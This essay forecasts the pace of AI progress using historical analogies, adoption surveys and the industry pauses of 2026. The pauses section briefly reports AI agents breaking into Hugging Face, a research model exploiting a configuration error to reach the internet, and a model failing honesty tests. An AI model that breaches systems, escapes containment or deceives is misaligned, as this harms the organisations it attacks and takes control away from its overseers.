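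*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how factories switched from steam to electric power. In a steam-driven factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money.

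By 1920 electric motors supplied about half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5 per cent a year through the 1920s, far faster than before the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this acceleration to factories designed around electric power.

Computers followed a similar course. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, by nearly 3 per cent a year over the next decade, and by about 1.5 per cent again after that. David and Wright wrote in 1999 that they saw signs of faster growth to come. They were right about the direction, but the surge had already begun and lasted only about five more years.

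The analogy was less useful for predicting dates. Electricity took about forty years to show up in manufacturing productivity. Counting forty years from the first commercial computers (1951) gives 1991, and from the first microprocessor (1971) gives 2011. The surge came in about 1995. David (1989) had warned that the comparison would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

Motors and computers kept improving throughout these delays. Slow adoption therefore postpones a technology's social effects, but it need not slow technical progress unless low sales leave companies without money to develop the next generation.

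### How fast businesses are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks on whether they have recently used AI. In the first half of November 2025, 17.3 per cent said they had, and by early October 2026 the share was 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, half of all businesses will be using AI in autumn 2029. If it follows an S-curve, half will be using it around the end of 2028 and 90 per cent in 2033.

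AI is spreading much faster than electric power did. On the S-curve, the odds that a business uses AI are growing by about 65 per cent a year, compared with about 16 per cent for electric power in factories between 1900 and 1920. However, the survey counts a business as a user even if it asked a chatbot only one question, whereas David's figures measure how much of the work electric motors were doing.

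How many businesses have adopted AI depends heavily on what counts as adoption.

| What counts | Which businesses | Share in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the last two weeks | US businesses with employees | 25% |
| Paid for an AI service | Customers of Ramp, a financial platform | 57% |
| Uses AI | Small firms from a Goldman Sachs programme | 86% |
| Has fully integrated AI into its main operations | The same small firms | 15% |

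The Goldman Sachs figures, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), cover only graduates of the bank's training programme. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI by September. That is close to Ramp's figure but twice the Census Bureau's. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on digital tools.

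The Census Bureau's figures on AI use can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of them that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later and found that 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI. We can't tell how much of the change is real, because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. Since the question changed, the share has risen steadily for firms of every size.

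Most businesses that pay for AI spend very little on it. Inc. Russia reports that Ramp's median customer spent $16 per employee in October, while the median among the top 1 per cent was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1 per cent of its customers account for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp customers. Engineering departments accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose. But adoption can be quick. The share going to customer support rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October.

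AI has spread furthest in software, but even there final output has grown much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. We would expect a gap of about this size between activity and releases if writing code makes up a little over a third of the work on a release and AI speeds up nothing else. In that case, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent.

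### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates their argument with an example from law. Making a better language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion. A forecaster who follows only the models may badly misjudge when diffusion will happen.

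Anyone can open a chatbot today, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that reorganising work around one still takes time. They also reject the idea that the technology determines its own future. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that they understate AI's impact.

Their opponents can reply that AI may speed up its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but an AI system can read a company's manuals, write software to connect itself to old databases, and answer the staff's questions. If AI becomes as capable as a good employee, a business could assign it work much as it would to a new recruit.

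This reply is convincing for office work that people can check quickly, but less so where the delay comes from a need for evidence or permission. A medical trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, however clever the machine that designed the treatment, and an insurer may want an accident record before it covers a driverless lorry.

Slow diffusion also matters less for the singularity than for the economy. AI can speed up AI research once a handful of companies have adopted it, even if other businesses don't. *AI 2027* takes place largely inside one such company. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that most businesses will take decades to reorganise and still be wrong about when AI will surpass the people who build it, as long as investors keep paying for the research.

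### Repairing the ozone layer

Societies can also respond to a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and world production fell for several years before rising again as other uses grew.

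In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. They soon strengthened it, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996. Chlorine from these gases peaked in the lower atmosphere in about 1993, and scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. The treaty came thirteen years after the 1974 warning and the peak about twenty years after it, and on the current estimate recovery would take about ninety.

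Several things made agreement easier. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. The harm threatened rich countries as well as poor ones. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected from far away. When factories in eastern China secretly used a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists found it in air samples, and emissions fell soon after they published their results.

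Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers. But a safer refrigerant still keeps food cold, while a company that gives up a more capable AI system gives up much of what its customers want. Air sampling can reveal secret CFC production, but not a secret training run. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

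### Aircraft, electricity and memory chips

Some trends bend without a treaty. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. Passenger aircraft still cruise at about 900. If their speed had continued to triple every 22 years, it would have reached about 24,000 kilometres an hour by 2024, close to the speed of a satellite.

Airliners stopped getting faster because too few people would pay for supersonic flight or put up with the noise. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel and is expensive. In the 1960s Boeing was so confident that passengers would move to faster aircraft that it designed the 747 to be easy to convert for freight. The United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner in 1971 and, because of the noise, banned supersonic civilian flights over land in 1973. Concorde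 flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airlines put only fourteen into service.

AI developers need electricity and chips, and supplies of both grow slowly. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and would use almost 3 per cent by 2030. A utility can take years to connect a large new site to the grid. Memory chips were also scarce. By the end of 2025, manufacturers' switch to the fast memory that AI processors need had sharply raised the price of ordinary memory. High prices encourage companies to build more factories, but these take years to complete and cannot relieve a shortage within months.

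These limits constrain forecasts for the 2030s more than forecasts for next year. A one-gigawatt data centre that doubled its consumption every year would, after nine years, need more electricity than the whole United States now uses on average. Growth at that rate could easily last until 2028 but not until 2045.

A temporary shortage also causes a fixed delay, whereas slower growth causes a delay that keeps increasing. Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months, and a shortage leaves the company with half as much as it would otherwise have had. If growth then continues at the old rate, the company reaches every later level six months late. If the shortage instead cuts growth to twofold a year, each doubling takes a year and adds another six months to the delay.

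### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early tests suggested that the company's upcoming Astra model might be extremely capable at cyberattacks. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured its systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic also paused training on unreleased models for several weeks after its own security incidents.

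On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Indian Express reports that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

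Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused again. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its secure systems and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

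OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It cancelled the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers therefore got a new version about two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on the planned date in October.

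At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

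| Delay in 2026 | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, announced in August | 2 weeks | OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| Anthropic's pause in training, disclosed in late August | Several weeks | Anthropic finished training another model by October |
| OpenAI's second pause, in September | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
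| OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | About 2½ to 7 weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 |

Outsiders can't verify the last of these delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company's share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

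### Whether progress slowed

No public measurement has yet shown that these delays slowed AI progress overall. Between mid-August and late October, while the industry was discussing a slowdown, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had almost doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. All these figures indicate faster progress, but they compare the whole period since October 2025 with earlier years, so a few slow weeks in August would hardly affect them.

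Naam's figures on real work at OpenAI grew slowly between June and October, a period that includes both of the company's pauses. The pauses may have contributed to the slow growth, but so may harder tasks, and nobody has separated their effects.

The delays are too short for the usual measures to detect. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a six-week delay lowers it by about 1.6 points and an 11-day delay by about 0.4. Old scores can change by more than that when Epoch adds new tests. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes it about 21 per cent shorter than it would have been, and METR's correction in March changed some horizons by almost as much.

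This also makes it hard to tell whether AI development returns to its trend after a pause. To catch up within a year, a company that loses six weeks would have to make 52 weeks' progress in 46, a rate about 13 per cent above normal. If it resumes its old rate instead, every later model will be six weeks late. There is some reason to expect a company to catch up partly, because it can keep installing chips during a pause and its researchers can keep planning. But METR's estimate for Anthropic is far too uncertain to show a 13 per cent change.

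The pauses show that companies will stop for days or weeks when they think something has gone wrong, but we can't treat them as evidence that AI progress corrects itself in either direction. If companies lost six weeks every year, progress would be about 12 per cent slower, and an event forecast for twenty years away would come about 2.6 years later. To slow progress by half, they would have to stop for half of every year.

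### Rivals and waiting periods

Competition limits what one company can achieve by stopping. If its rivals work independently, a leading company that pauses delays the best available AI by the length of its pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. A company that is three months ahead and stops for a year delays it by three months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

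But rivals learn from each other's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, copy efficient methods and follow published research. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. The article concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead. Competition therefore does a lot to restore the trend when one company stops, but less when all the leaders do.

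A compulsory waiting period could do more than an occasional pause, because it would slow the feedback from one AI system to the next. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. To estimate the largest effect this could have, suppose that AI does all the work of improving AI, so that research speed is proportional to the ability of the models in use. If ability would normally double in a time T, a wait of w lengthens the doubling time to T′, where

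T′ = T × 2^(w/T′)

The newest model is better than the one researchers may use by a factor of 2^(w/T′). If the doubling time is normally four months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen it to 4.3 months, a 60-day wait to 5.2 and a 90-day wait to 5.7. Over the seven doublings required for METR's time horizon to reach a working year, Anthropic's wait would add about two months, and the proposed law about eight to twelve. The real effects would be smaller, since people and extra computing power also contribute to progress, and a company might describe some of its capabilities work as safety research, which Anthropic's rule exempts.

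Other measures might slow the rate of progress more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thinks the delay matters less than the rest of Amodei's essay, where he says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation it covers. The extra computation is ongoing, but if computing power grows fourfold a year, it sets the company back only once, by less than seven weeks.

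### How far to trust the dates

People who distrust dated forecasts can argue that the pressure to slow AI development grows as AI gets more capable. The companies paused in 2026 because their systems had become dangerous enough to break into other organisations' computers. The next incident may be worse and could prompt a much stronger response, as the discovery of the ozone hole did for CFCs. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. A forecaster who extends the curve without accounting for this will tend to predict dates that are too early. A serious accident could stop the work for years, so a sensible range of dates should extend later than the curve alone suggests.

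But every pause that has ended was short, and OpenAI ended its own by fixing the problem that caused it. Companies have strong reasons to continue. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead on both safety and capability draws its rivals into racing on both. Treaties are also slow. If AI took as long as CFCs did to go from warning to treaty, a 2026 warning would lead to a treaty in 2039, twelve years after the AI Futures Project's date.

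At present the second argument is stronger for forecasts a year or two ahead, because nothing companies or governments have done would move a date by much more than a few months. The first argument gets stronger for longer forecasts, because several incidents, elections and shortages could happen before 2045, and a forecaster can't know which way they will move the date.

We can't use historical examples to estimate how often such responses succeed, because people choose the examples after learning the outcomes. The ozone treaty is famous because it worked. A writer who chose leaded petrol instead would conclude that correction takes almost a century, since health experts warned about it in 1925, soon after companies began adding lead, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

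The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of case. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster, but the number of passengers grew from about 100 million in 1960 to more than four billion in 2019. Processor clock speeds stalled while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. The same industry can therefore have some trends that bent and others that held. A fair estimate would require listing many trends, along with the measures and the warnings people had at the time, before looking up what happened to them.
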